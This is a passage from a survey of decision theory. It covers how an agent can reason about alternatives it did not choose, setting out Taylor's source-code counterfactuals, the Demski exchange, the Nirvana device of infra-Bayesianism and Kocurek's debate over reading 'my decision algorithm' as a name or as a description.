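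Part of the post is an attempt to justify causal reasoning with less circularity. Suppose someone is about to run a program and treats the future as a function of its code. If two programs differ only in that one follows CDT in more of its decisions, that one has better expected results, provided that the designer cares about consequences, the programs have unlimited time to compute, and the code affects the world only through its outputs. As tailcalled points out, the last assumption fails if the code is public, because others can then read it and predict what it will do. The argument therefore doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor does that.

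A designer who compares two programs is still using counterfactuals, so tailcalled turns to evolution, which needs no imagined comparison. Organisms with slightly different DNA actually live and reproduce, and those that reason causally leave more descendants. This account describes only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise. The post concedes that some circularity may return when we say that they left more descendants *because* they reasoned causally. A commenter, Martín Soto, objected to the argument about programs that judging one decision theory to outperform another already requires a decision theory. The evolutionary account avoids that objection, but it explains only why people reason about alternatives, not what they should put in the opaque box when they do.

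Leong made some progress on the circle in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022), after a conversation with Stephen Casper. Casper had argued that decision theory is about which source code to run. He imagined an agent outside the universe using CDT to choose the code of an agent inside it, and concluded that the outside agent should choose code that follows FDT. This argument seems to undermine itself, because if CDT is mistaken, there is little reason to trust its recommendation. Leong suggested treating the argument as one step in a search for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements until they fit together. They have to start with some theory, and it isn't absurd for that theory to lead them to a better one. Leong wasn't sure this was the best way to handle the circle.

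A causal decision theorist can accept Casper's argument without giving up CDT. The outside agent chooses the code before any predictor reads it, so its choice causes the prediction, and CDT already favours committing to one-boxing when that is possible. An existing agent whose predictor has already made its prediction isn't choosing its code in that way.

As of April 2025, Leong's last posts in *Counterfactuals*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, date from August and December 2022. By then he traced the confusion to a change in how people picture the world. At first they think that several choices are really open to them and that the best choice is the best of these. Then they come to believe that the world is deterministic and only one choice was ever going to happen. They still want to choose well, so they need something in the new picture to replace the old options. He thought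 it unsurprising that people who replace them in different ways end up with different kinds of decision theory.

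## Letting the source code vary with the policy, 2020–2021

Leong compared worlds that contain different agents, but he had not explained why someone asking about one agent should accept another in its place. In 2020, Jessica Taylor gave a reason on LessWrong that starts from what an agent observes about itself.

She imagines a robot that studies physics, finds out that it is a robot, and reads its own source code, A. It has to choose between actions X and Y, believes it could do either, and does X. Later it runs A on the observations it had before the choice, and A outputs X. For the robot to keep its earlier belief that it could have done Y, there should be a possible world where it did Y, with the same laws of physics and the same observations. But one of those observations was that its code is A, so in that world A outputs Y on the same input for which A outputs X.

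Taylor thinks nobody has given a good account of such worlds and that in a sense nobody could, because anyone who reasons about one for long enough will reach a contradiction. A commenter replied that people often entertain hypotheticals without trouble by keeping them in a sandbox, apart from their beliefs about the actual world. Taylor answered that the sandbox doesn't help in this case, because anyone who has the text of A can compute inside the sandbox that it outputs X. The contradiction therefore arises even without a memory of what the robot did.

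The robot's question still needs an answer, so Taylor proposed two replacements for the impossible world.

### No fact of the matter

Under what she calls counterfactual nonrealism, there are only the observations and actions that actually occur, and there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so both actions are possible as far as it can tell. It can look for statements such as "if I do X, I get at least 10", where "if" has its logic-textbook meaning, and choose the action with the best guarantee. The proof-searching agents of 2010 and 2011 worked this way.

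These statements stop being useful once the robot has worked out that A outputs X, because every sentence that begins "if I did Y" is then true, whatever comes next. Taylor had held this view until shortly before she wrote, and her main objection is that it makes what is possible depend on who is asking. An onlooker with a faster computer may already know that the robot will do X, in which case she can't judge the choice by comparing X with Y. Two onlookers who have computed different amounts may disagree about whether the robot chose well.

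Nonrealism has other problems. An agent that becomes certain of its action too early is vulnerable to spurious counterfactuals, so it probably needs the chicken rule. A nonrealist agent also abandons its own plans in the counterfactual mugging. Suppose a coin toss replaces the digit of pi, with the same payment of $100 on tails and reward of $10,000 on heads. An agent that planned to pay keeps the $100 once it has seen tails, because it considers only what follows from its act now.

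Abram Demski, who had also been moving away from nonrealism, thought Taylor had picked a weak version of it. He proposed that the agent ask how likely each outcome is *given* that it does Y. We can avoid undefined probabilities by following the philosopher Alan Hájek, who treats conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. Demski claimed that an agent much like an EDT agent could then handle both the 5-and-10 problem and Troll Bridge, though he didn't prove it in the exchange.

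### Another policy needs other code

Taylor's second replacement relies on the fact that one piece of deterministic code cannot carry out two policies. If the robot had done Y on reading "A", it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, so it would not have read "A". Taylor concludes that the robot's question contains a mistake. The robot varies its choice while holding its observations fixed, as people normally do, but here one of the observations depends on the policy that the choice belongs to.

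The case resembles transparent boxes with a perfect predictor, where only an agent that will one-box can see the million. Here, only an agent that does X on reading "A" can correctly read "A". Suppose for simplicity that the other code is a program B, which we can write in two ways.

| Program | On reading "A" | On reading "B" | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | X | "A" | X |
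| B, first version | Y | Y | "B" | Y |
| B, second version | Y | X | "B" | X |

Both versions of B have the policy the robot is asking about, since both would do Y on reading "A". But neither ever reads "A", and the second version never does Y. So what the robot would have done depends on how its other policy responds to the text it would really have read. (A commenter pointed out that this assumes the robot reads its code correctly. Somebody might show the text of A to a robot that runs B. There is then a consistent world where a robot reads "A" and does Y, but it is mistaken about its code.)

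Taylor came to prefer this view because every world in the comparison is consistent, so the agent can reason about each one for as long as it likes. The view also lets an onlooker ask how a robot with different code would have fared, even after she has traced A to the end. And because the supposition changes a whole policy, the view fits naturally with UDT, which keeps to its plan in the counterfactual mugging.

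Taylor's agent also doesn't need the chicken rule. The misleading proof in the 5-and-10 problem depends on the agent working out that its code takes the $5. When Taylor's agent considers taking the $10, it supposes that it has different code. The proof is still valid for the old code, but it doesn't apply to the agent in the supposition, which takes the $10 and gets $10. Leong's agent avoided the proof by forgetting its code, whereas Taylor's agent sets that knowledge aside only while it considers doing something else.

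On this view, what an agent observes now may depend on its whole policy, including what it would do later. We normally assume that what someone has seen by Monday depends only on what she did before Monday, and standard mathematical models of an agent and its environment are built on the same assumption. But Taylor's robot may read one text on Monday instead of another because of what it would do on Tuesday. Taylor admits that this makes problems harder to analyse. She hopes to find simple kinds of environment where the usual assumption is safe, but says we must not use it where an agent learns its own code.

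Leong went further and suggested that we could perhaps say one-boxing causes the box to be full, since the laws of physics work nearly as well backwards as forwards. He only sketched the idea and said he didn't know enough physics to judge it. Taylor doesn't need this idea, because causes can come before their effects as usual in each of the histories she compares.

Taylor's proposal also doesn't specify a unique program B, and she agreed with a commenter about this. She said this makes no difference in most decision problems and that in some there is a family of programs to choose from, but she accepted that it is a theoretical problem.

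### The likeliest world where a good optimizer errs

Demski was unsympathetic at first. He asked why changing the code was any better than keeping it and imagining that it ran differently. The new code would conflict with whatever led the programmers to write the old code, so changing it only moved the difficulty to an earlier point in time.

Taylor replied that there need not be a conflict. A robot that finds its code is B should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B and that something led them to do so. We can trace the difference back to different initial conditions, different laws of physics, a chance event that went another way, or a difference in which of the world's agents the robot is. She hadn't worked this out in detail, but she did not see it leading to a contradiction, whereas a logical counterfactual contains one from the start.

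Demski thought that answer made matters worse, because it implied enormous changes to the world. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path that pays 10 and a right path that pays 5, and has learned from long experience to go left. To consider going right, it has to suppose that it has a program that goes right despite that experience. Perhaps such a program would most likely exist in a world where this choice hardly ever comes up, so nobody needed a program that handles it well. In that world the right path might easily pay 100. The agent would conclude that going right is better, and in the real world it would get 5 instead of 10.

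Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals are no less odd, since in them a known optimizer produces an obviously inferior result. Demski thought she had missed the point. He was objecting that the rewards in a very different world have little to do with the decision at hand, however plausible that world is.

### Exception selves

To make the problem more precise, Demski used Taylor's idea of what the alternative programs might look like. Each program, which Demski calls an exception self, is an optimizer with a built-in exception. The Nth exception self goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. Otherwise it behaves like the real agent.

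Demski supposes that the worlds that produce such programs are a little wild, so that their rewards vary a lot. Say that one in ten of these worlds is much better than anything the agent could achieve in the real one. Among the first ten exception selves, we then expect about one to live in a wonderful world. (If the worlds are independent, the chance of at least one is about 65%.)

Suppose the very lucky exception self is the tenth. Like the real agent, it starts by going left every time. After ten turns the exception applies, so an agent with this history that goes right now would be the tenth exception self, and going right looks excellent. The agent goes right on turns 11 and 12, which brings its share of right turns above a tenth, and going right no longer looks attractive. It goes left until turn 20, when the share is back to exactly a tenth, and then goes right again on turns 21, 31,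 and so on.

The agent never learns to go left more than nine times in ten, and it averages about 9.5 per turn instead of 10. The loss is small, but it never goes away, and the agent ought to find this problem easy. Demski says the agent copies its lucky counterpart because doing anything else would prove that it isn't the lucky one.

He admitted that he was being loose about how such an agent would reason, and one step does need care. The agent receives 5 each time it goes right, which should count as evidence against any world where going right yields 100. A world can keep attracting the agent only if its good fortune lies somewhere the agent hasn't looked yet, perhaps in a much later reward. Demski's enticing world meets this condition, since it looks much like the real one except that the agent in it certainly goes right.

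### Taylor's reply and the smoking lesion

Taylor bases her reply on what a utility function is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some function. Taylor takes this to mean that the function summarizes the agent's policy. While an agent is still deciding on a policy, it can have only a preliminary idea, which she calls U, of its utility function. If it then adopts a policy that doesn't maximize U, U was not its utility function.

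Suppose the agent believes that going left is best according to U, and considers going right on the tenth turn. There are three ways to make sense of this:

- Going right maximizes U.
- The agent maximizes something other than U.
- The agent doesn't maximize anything.

A logical counterfactual takes the first option, since it keeps the code that maximizes U and changes the result. Taylor finds this the strangest of the three. We can easily imagine a program with unusual aims or a built-in exception, but we struggle to imagine how a path that scores lower on U could maximize U.

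That seems right about which supposition is hardest to believe, but it doesn't answer Demski's complaint about the rewards. Even though FDT's supposition is impossible, the right path still gives a reward of 5 under it, because the agent holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on its decision function. Taylor's proposal uses possible worlds, but it doesn't require the path to give the same reward in them as in the actual world.

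She acknowledged that her second and third options could be troublingly strange. An agent with complicated aims probably came about differently from one with simple aims, so each odd exception an agent makes is further evidence that something unusual produced it. She compared this with the smoking lesion problem.

| | Smoking lesion | Left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Act in question | Smoking | Going right |
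| What the act itself does | Gives some pleasure | Costs 5 |
| What the act is evidence of | A lesion | An unusual origin for the agent's code |
| What tends to accompany that | Cancer | In Demski's example, great good fortune |
| What an agent that follows the evidence does | Doesn't smoke | Goes right |

A small change in the evidence can change the decision. If the lucky world is worth 1,000 more than the real one, going right looks better whenever it raises the probability of being in the lucky world by more than half a percentage point.

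Taylor expected her view to have a lot in common with EDT, because both treat the sort of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. This works well in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction comes after the code and depends on it. In the other two cases, the cancer and the good fortune are associated with whatever produced the agent. Letting the effects of the agent's code vary while holding its causes fixed would give sensible advice in all three cases. But the code would then no longer fit the agent's past, and Taylor avoided such mismatches by letting the past differ.

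By the end, Demski found the idea more plausible than he had at first, though he still expected it to fail on the problem he had described. Taylor's agent uses everything it has computed, but chooses its policy as if it had not yet made its observations. Demski disliked treating logical and empirical uncertainty so differently, but he saw the appeal, since nobody had found a good way to treat them alike except by having the agent update on everything.

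### Changing the code at one point only

A commenter proposed a simpler way to choose the substitute program. In the alternative world, the robot runs A′, which is like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. The idea comes from Pearl's "twin network", which sets an altered copy of a causal model beside the original and gives both the same background factors. The commenter and several colleagues had extended the method to arbitrary programs in a paper with working code, including an example about predators and prey. Taylor accepted A′ as a special case of her view, one that changes the code as little as possible.

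If we replace the agent at the two paths with A′ and change nothing else, A′ goes right and gets 5, so the real agent correctly prefers left. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff for A′, or any other substitute program, also depends on whether we install it before the predictor examines the robot. Making the smallest edit to the program therefore doesn't settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers.

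It can also mislead an agent at Troll Bridge. A′ would cross only because of an inserted special case, which is a stupid reason to cross, and the troll might well punish it. An agent that judged crossing by what happens to A′ would then not cross, even if a program that crossed for good reasons would have been safe. Taylor mentioned that using such special cases to evaluate the alternative could go wrong.

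Another commenter objected that if some process caused the agent to exist, something about that process must have been different for the agent to have different code. This leads back to Demski's problem, because his exception selves, like A′, are optimizers with a single exception. The edit to the code is tiny, but the most likely history of a program with such an exception may be very different from A's.

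We could leave the history unchanged. The exception then appears in the code without a cause, which in effect moves Lewis's small miracle from the moment of choice to the moment when somebody wrote the program. Or we could trace the change back to the initial conditions, as Dorr does for human choices. If the world contains real chance, we could change less, since a random event while the programmers were at work might have altered one line and little else. Taylor's list of places where the difference could end includes random events, but her view doesn't require the agent to prefer them.

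A further comment illustrated this choice more generally with the sentence "if the vase had not been broken, the floor would not have been wet". One approach is to add "the vase is not broken" to everything we know and look for a kind of reasoning that can tolerate the contradiction. The other is to first delete the fact that the vase broke and anything that implies it. This avoids the contradiction, but somebody has to decide what to delete, and different deletions can give different answers. The commenter wanted the method for engineering and was willing to leave that decision to the designer. That is less satisfying for an agent like Taylor's robot, which has no designer available to tell it which facts to delete.

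### An infinite reward for defying the prediction

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a way to restrict an agent to consistent outcomes without requiring it to imagine having different code. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduces their theory, infra-Bayesianism, as an answer to two problems: the true environment may lie outside everything the agent can consider, and it may be able to simulate what the agent will do.

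In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of such probability distributions. For example, it might require every second digit in a sequence to be 0 and leave the other digits unconstrained. The agent judges each policy by how well it would do under the worst distribution in the set, without assigning probabilities to the distributions themselves.

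For Newcomb's problem, the set contains two environments, one where the prediction is fixed at "one" and one where it is fixed at "two". The prediction doesn't depend on the agent's choice in either environment, so the agent can one-box or two-box in both, and all four cells of the payoff table are possible. An agent that planned only for the worst case would two-box, because its worst payoff would then be $1,000 instead of nothing.

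Appel and Kosoy's *Belief functions and decision theory* (2020) therefore adds the rule that if the agent ever acts against the fixed prediction, it goes to "Nirvana" and receives an infinite reward.

| | Prediction fixed at "one" | Prediction fixed at "two" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, ordinary payoffs | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-boxing, ordinary payoffs | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
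| One-boxing, with Nirvana | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing, with Nirvana | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent plans for the worst case, and an infinite reward is never the worst case, so the two cells where the prediction fails don't affect its choice and it one-boxes. The reverse also works, as Kosoy confirmed in a discussion of the theory. An agent that plans for the *best* case one-boxes if a failed prediction gives it an infinite loss. But if an agent that plans for the worst case faces that infinite loss, every option looks infinitely bad and it has no reason to prefer any of them.

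One reader asked why anyone would add infinite rewards to certain cells in order to ignore them, rather than cross them out by hand. The objection is fair for this table, where crossing out the same two cells leaves Shminux's list of possible worlds. Appel later reported that the infinite rewards, which began as a hack that happened to work, follow directly from the most elegant form of the mathematics. They also help an agent that must calculate, because each environment in the set responds to whatever the agent does, so the agent never has to reason from a contradiction. A failed prediction contradicts the statement that the predictor is perfect, but the cell still describes a consistent world in which she was wrong.

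A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* suspected that the device was only a disguise for EDT with zero probability on worlds where the predictor errs. The reply conceded that the two match exactly in Newcomb's problem but said that they come apart in the counterfactual mugging. We can check this with the coin and the amounts used above:

- If the prediction is fixed at "pay", an agent that pays expects half of $10,000 minus half of $100, which is $4,950. An agent that refuses has an even chance of defying the prediction, so its expected reward is infinite.
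- If the prediction is fixed at "refuse", an agent that refuses gets nothing, and one that pays has an even chance of Nirvana.

The worst case is $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent plans to pay. When the coin lands tails, an EDT agent would ignore the heads outcome and keep its $100. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of the value it would have received on the observations it didn't make. That value is $5,000 if the prediction is "pay" and nothing if it is "refuse", so the agent still compares $4,950 with $0 and pays. Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent that updates this way never disagrees with its earlier judgement of which policy is better.

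A comment under Taylor's post compared her robot with the theory, then still called quasi-Bayesianism. Learning "my code is A" is much like learning "the predictor expects me to do what A does". Taylor agreed. An agent that compares policies has to imagine the predictor expecting something else, just as her robot has to imagine reading other code. In the device's terms, a robot that reads "A" and does Y has defied a prediction, and that branch is discarded.

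It isn't obvious that the device also escapes Demski's objection. Within a single hypothesis, adding a lucky world can't make an option look better, since only the worst case counts. But the agent also assigns ordinary probabilities to its different hypotheses, and according to the same comment, the decisive hypothesis is whichever predicts the highest reward for an agent that exploits it. If some hypothesis guarantees 100 for going right, the agent might go right, get 5, and drop the hypothesis. This test would not rule out a hypothesis under which the reward arrives only much later.

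### When the agent gets no chance to defy

The device depends on the agent having some chance to prove a false prediction wrong. The agent may have no such chance when the boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect. Suppose the predictor fills the large box if and only if the fixed prediction says that the agent one-boxes on seeing it full. The table uses the earlier payoffs.

| Agent's policy | Worst fixed prediction for it | Worst case | Payoff if she predicts the policy correctly |
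|---|---|---|---|
| One if full, one if empty | Two if full, one if empty | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| One if full, two if empty | Two if full, two if empty | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two if full, one if empty | Two if full, one if empty | $0 | $0 |
| Two if full, two if empty | Two if full, two if empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If a predictor wrongly expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty. An agent that one-boxes on a full box and two-boxes on an empty one then never sees a full box, so it can't show that the prediction was false. The device therefore rates this policy no higher than always two-boxing, although a correct predictor would have paid the agent a million.

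*Belief functions and decision theory* identifies which problems cause this trouble. The device works when an agent makes a bad situation worse to stop it from arising, as in refusing to pay in XOR blackmail. A false prediction then puts the agent in the bad situation, where it can act against the prediction. The device fails when an agent has to give something up in a good situation for that situation to arise, because a false prediction keeps the agent out of that situation.

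One remedy is to let the predictor err with a tiny probability. The agent then has some chance of reaching Nirvana, and any positive chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. (Appel and Kosoy also consider a large finite reward, which makes the mathematics cleaner but can't outweigh an error that the agent could expose only very rarely or very late.) The result is similar if the agent occasionally does the opposite of what it intended and the predictor takes this into account.

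A more unusual remedy keeps the predictor perfect but labels certain zero-probability outcomes "possible". It treats each as having a chance smaller than any positive number but still enough to make the expected reward infinite. When the full box has that label, a false prediction of two-boxing is no longer the worst case for an agent that would one-box, and the million counts again.

We can also give up the fixed predictions and assign each policy its outcomes directly, as the earlier policy table did for transparent boxes. Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent that does this for a single environment makes the same choice as UDT. Their proof requires that changing what a policy does in the distant future has little effect on what happens now. A predictor who fills the box if she expects one-boxing in the next hundred rounds satisfies this condition, but one who requires one-boxing in every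 round forever does not.

This match with UDT assumes that the agent starts with a correct description of the problem. *Belief functions and decision theory* calls its own treatment of the standard problems cheating, in a sense, because it gives the agent the right hypothesis and leaves open whether the agent could have learned it. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer introduction, covers Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and the counterfactual mugging for agents that face the same problem repeatedly and have to learn how it works.

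## Is "my decision algorithm" a name or a description? The debate since 2018

Taylor's robot considered another action by supposing that it had different code. An FDT agent instead asks what would happen if the decision function it is actually using gave a different output. Philosophers who read Yudkowsky and Soares's paper wondered why the agent should frame its question in a way that requires it to suppose something impossible.

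Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). One of his complaints starts from how mathematicians use false suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1, and derive a larger prime. They accept that if there were a largest prime, there would be a larger one. In general, they accept "if X were true, Y would be true" whenever Y follows mathematically from X, even if Y is a contradiction.

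Schwarz says "FDT is doomed" if FDT agents have to suppose things in this way. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then "FDT recommends two-boxing" is mathematically false, and everything follows from it, including that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

Mathematicians don't always reason like this, though. A commenter on LessWrong gave the example of tests for whether a large number is prime. A typical test runs random checks that a prime always passes and other numbers usually fail. To decide how much a run of passes should raise our confidence that a particular number is prime, we need the chance that it would have passed if it were not prime. If it is prime, that supposition is impossible, but we can still get a sensible answer from a theorem about non-prime numbers in general. However, we ask this question only while we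 don't know whether the number is prime, whereas Schwarz's objection is hardest to answer for someone who already knows what FDT recommends.

Schwarz also asked what FDT does in other problems when we suppose that it two-boxes in this one. If its other outputs may change too, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. He also doubted that an agent's probabilities would still obey the rules of probability after the agent supposed something mathematically impossible.

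He saw a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who two-boxes in this problem". Many possible agents two-box, so it is possible to be one of them. To him, Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to assume that an FDT agent is certain it follows FDT, and stays certain whatever it supposes. He guessed they had a reason for this but couldn't find it in the paper.

### A name and a description of the same function

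Kocurek developed this suggestion in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). He is a causal decision theorist, but he grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument and asks whether the theory needs impossible suppositions to reach them.

He represents a decision algorithm as a function δ that gives each option in a decision situation Δ an expected value. The agent chooses the option with the highest value. In his formula, the value of an option a under FDT is

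FDT(Δ, a) = Σ P(s ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) × V(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world s, and V(a, s) is how good it is to do a in state s. "argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a" means that δ gives option a the highest value. P(s ‖ X) is the probability of s on the supposition that X is true. For simplicity, Kocurek takes this to be the probability that s would be true if X were true, as Gibbard and Harper did. Their formula for CDT differs only in that the agent supposes that it does a.

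Whether the supposition in Kocurek's formula is impossible depends on whether we read δ as a name or a description. The number of planets could have been odd, since the solar system could have had a ninth planet, but eight could not have been odd, even though eight is the number of planets. This is because "eight" names a particular number, while "the number of planets" describes however many planets there are.

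"My decision algorithm" can be read as a name or as a description. If it names the function the agent actually uses, and that function one-boxes, then "my decision algorithm picks two-boxing" is false in every possible world. If it is a description, it refers to whatever function the agent uses in the world under consideration, so the sentence is true in every possible world where the agent uses a two-boxing function. Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings. Yudkowsky and Soares use the phrase as a name.

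Kocurek argues that the description suits most agents better. People have little insight into how they make decisions, so they don't know which function they use. Asking what would follow if a particular function gave a different output helps only someone who is certain that the function is hers. An agent who uses the description can include her uncertainty about which function she uses in the calculation.

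### Does the description keep FDT's verdicts?

According to Kocurek, the description is arguably enough to give FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, he treats the algorithm's recommendation as a common cause of the choice and the prediction, because the predictor has some reliable sign of what the algorithm recommends. Each option then has the same expected payoff as it does under FDT.

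This gives FDT's verdict only if the agent already had its two-boxing algorithm when the predictor examined it, and the description doesn't guarantee that. On Lewis's account of closeness, a small miracle could change the algorithm just before the choice, after the predictor has filled the box. The agent would then two-box for $1,001,000.

In the smoking lesion problem, the counterfactual must not change events too far in the past. Kocurek places the lesion at birth, before it influences whether the person smokes. If we hold the lesion fixed and suppose an algorithm that recommends smoking, the risk of cancer stays the same, so the agent smokes. If we let the past vary to explain the new algorithm, the agent refrains, which is the same problem Leong's construction had with this case.

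The blogger Bentham's Bulldog shows how easily this can go wrong in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). Suppose the agent asks what it would expect if it *learned* that its algorithm recommends smoking. It would expect to have the lesion, so it would refrain, just like an EDT agent. Kocurek avoids this because his P(s ‖ X) supposes X causally instead of conditioning on the news that X. The verdict depends on this kind of supposition as much as on the description. In effect, his agent applies CDT's method to the choice of an algorithm instead of an act. Schwarz had already noted that FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's earlier "Disposition-Based Decision Theory".

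For Death in Damascus, Kocurek uses an older version in which Death follows a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. Fleeing to Aleppo would mean losing a night's sleep. If the agent's algorithm recommended fleeing, the book would list Aleppo, so fleeing gains nothing and the agent should stay. This reasoning again depends on timing. If Death consulted the algorithm yesterday, a different algorithm would have led to a different entry. If he wrote the book before the agent was born, the closest world with a different algorithm may contain the same book, and fleeing the listed city would save the agent's life. Treating "my decision algorithm" as the name of a function avoids this difficulty, because a function's output isn't an event with a date.

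The three problems also leave out the cases where the name and the description differ most. In the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, an FDT agent cooperates because both players compute the same function. If "my algorithm" describes whatever function I use, my twin's function need not change when mine does. Leong's construction had the same gap. With my twin's choice fixed, defecting pays $1,000 more, so I defect. To recover cooperation, I could suppose that "the algorithm that my twin and I share" were different. That world is also possible, but the description now includes the link between the players that the agent wanted to establish.

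Schwarz's own counterexample to FDT goes the other way. Someone is deciding whether to have a child, which would make his life miserable. He values existing even if he is miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and he would not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have a child and be miserable. If he instead supposes that only his own algorithm changes, his father's choice stays the same, and he can remain childless and content.

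| Problem | With a named function | With "the algorithm I use" |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | One-box, if the algorithm was in place before the prediction |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Smoke, if the lesion stays fixed |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | Stay, if the algorithm was in place before the book |
| Twin in another room | Cooperate | Defect, unless her algorithm changes too |
| Schwarz's father and son | Have a child | Have none, unless the father's algorithm changes too |

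A defender of FDT who wants twins to cooperate but dislikes the advice to the son has to decide whose algorithms change in the counterfactual, as well as whether "my decision algorithm" is a name or a description. Neither reading gives her both results on its own.

Reading the phrase as a description does help with a different objection from Bentham's Bulldog. A predictor who simulates someone will rarely run exactly the same function as that person. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is then no fact of the matter about whether her function's output would change if mine did, so FDT gives no clear advice even in Newcomb's problem. On the descriptive reading, we suppose instead that the predictor examined an agent with a two-boxing algorithm, and ask what she would have predicted using her method. Whether or not she judges such agents well, this is an ordinary question about cause and effect.

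### When an agent would keep its algorithm whatever it recommended

The name and the description give the same results if the agent meets a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Write δ for the function the agent actually uses, as a name, and δ̂ for "the agent's algorithm", as a description. The condition is

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1

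In words, the agent is certain that it would still be using δ if its algorithm picked a, and also if δ itself picked a. With some modest assumptions about suppositions, we can show that the two ways of understanding "my algorithm" then lead to the same choice:

1. Suppose that the agent's algorithm, whatever it is, picks two-boxing. By the condition, its algorithm is certain to be δ, so δ is certain to pick two-boxing.
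2. Suppose instead that δ picks two-boxing. By the condition, the agent is certain to be using δ, so its algorithm is certain to pick two-boxing.
3. Each supposition makes the other certain. Kocurek assumes that such suppositions have the same consequences, so every state of the world has the same probability under both, and two-boxing has the same expected value.

Counterfactual Robustness conflicts with Daniel Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, as Kocurek notes in a footnote. Nolan, who brought impossible worlds into the theory of counterfactuals in 1997, proposed that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. "The agent's algorithm picks two-boxing" is true in some possible worlds, where the agent uses a function other than δ, so by Nolan's condition we should look at those worlds. An agent that satisfies Counterfactual Robustness instead looks at an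 impossible world where δ two-boxes.

He thinks few people meet the condition. Someone might learn her algorithm through years of therapy or brain scans, or a decision theorist might become so convinced of a theory that she was certain to follow it whatever it recommended. The condition may be more reasonable for an artificial agent with access to its own source code, the kind of agent Soares and Fallenstein were interested in. Yudkowsky and Soares also tend to discuss what FDT recommends as if the agent knew that FDT was its algorithm.

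But knowing one's own code isn't enough. Taylor's robot knows its code and still supposes that it would have had different code if it had acted differently. Counterfactual Robustness requires certainty about which code the agent would have had, and reading its actual code doesn't provide that certainty. The committed decision theorist is a better example than the program because her certainty is explicitly about what she would do if the theory recommended something else.

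### Three accounts of an impossible output

Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable for agents that meet the condition, and he groups the available accounts of counterpossibles into three families. We can apply each to an agent whose function f returns "one" in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor by asking what would happen if f returned "two".

Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity to ours. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, motivate this with two sentences about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with a compass and straightedge. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" sounds true, while "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false. Stalnaker's and Lewis's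 accounts make both true, as they do every counterpossible. If we allow impossible worlds, the second sentence is false, because the children are still ill in the closest world where Hobbes succeeds.

Huang and Wen divide the worlds further. Some obey classical logic but violate what philosophers call metaphysical necessities, such as a world where gold has atomic number 50 instead of 79. We can still reason about gold there in the usual way and conclude that it would be a metal. Other worlds break the laws of logic. Each sentence in them is true or false by stipulation, so "P" can be true while "P or Q" is false.

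Huang and Wen's system isn't about decision theory, but it shows what would have to fail in a world where f returns "two". The output of f follows from its definition by elementary arithmetic, so if f keeps its definition, either some elementary fact of arithmetic or logic itself must fail. If arithmetic holds and logic fails, the rules of their basic system guarantee only that the supposition implies itself. It no longer follows that two-boxing pays a billion dollars, but it also doesn't follow that the opaque box is empty.

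The similarity ranking has to determine whether f returns the same output for the predictor and the agent. In one impossible world, f returns "two" for both, and the agent gets $1,000. In another, f returns "one" for the predictor and "two" for the agent, who gets $1,001,000. The second world differs less from ours in its history, but the first preserves the predictor's success. Horgan and the two-boxers disagreed about the same choice between possible worlds, and using impossible worlds instead doesn't help resolve the disagreement.

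Other philosophers extend causal graphs with nodes for mathematical facts, and let arrows run from these facts to the events that hold because of them. FDT's graph method does this too. Setting f's output to "two" empties the box only if an arrow runs from that output to the prediction. Without that arrow, the agent gets $1,001,000. Kocurek doubts that any single graph or similarity ranking works for every case. He suggests tailoring them to particular uses, perhaps by having artificial agents learn which ones earn the most utility in typical situations. Agents that draw the arrow to the prediction will earn more in Newcomb's problem, so this learning would favour the arrow, but two-boxers won't accept earnings as a test of the graph.

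Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak have defended an approach that keeps mathematical truths fixed and varies the meanings of words. To suppose something impossible, we look for a world and an interpretation of our language that together make the supposed sentence true. We then check whether the consequence is also true in that world under that interpretation. Kocurek and Jerzak proved that, for a simple language of counterfactuals, this gives the same logic as impossible worlds. Kocurek also thinks it explains how we come to know such conditionals, since we can all consider what would be true if words meant something else.

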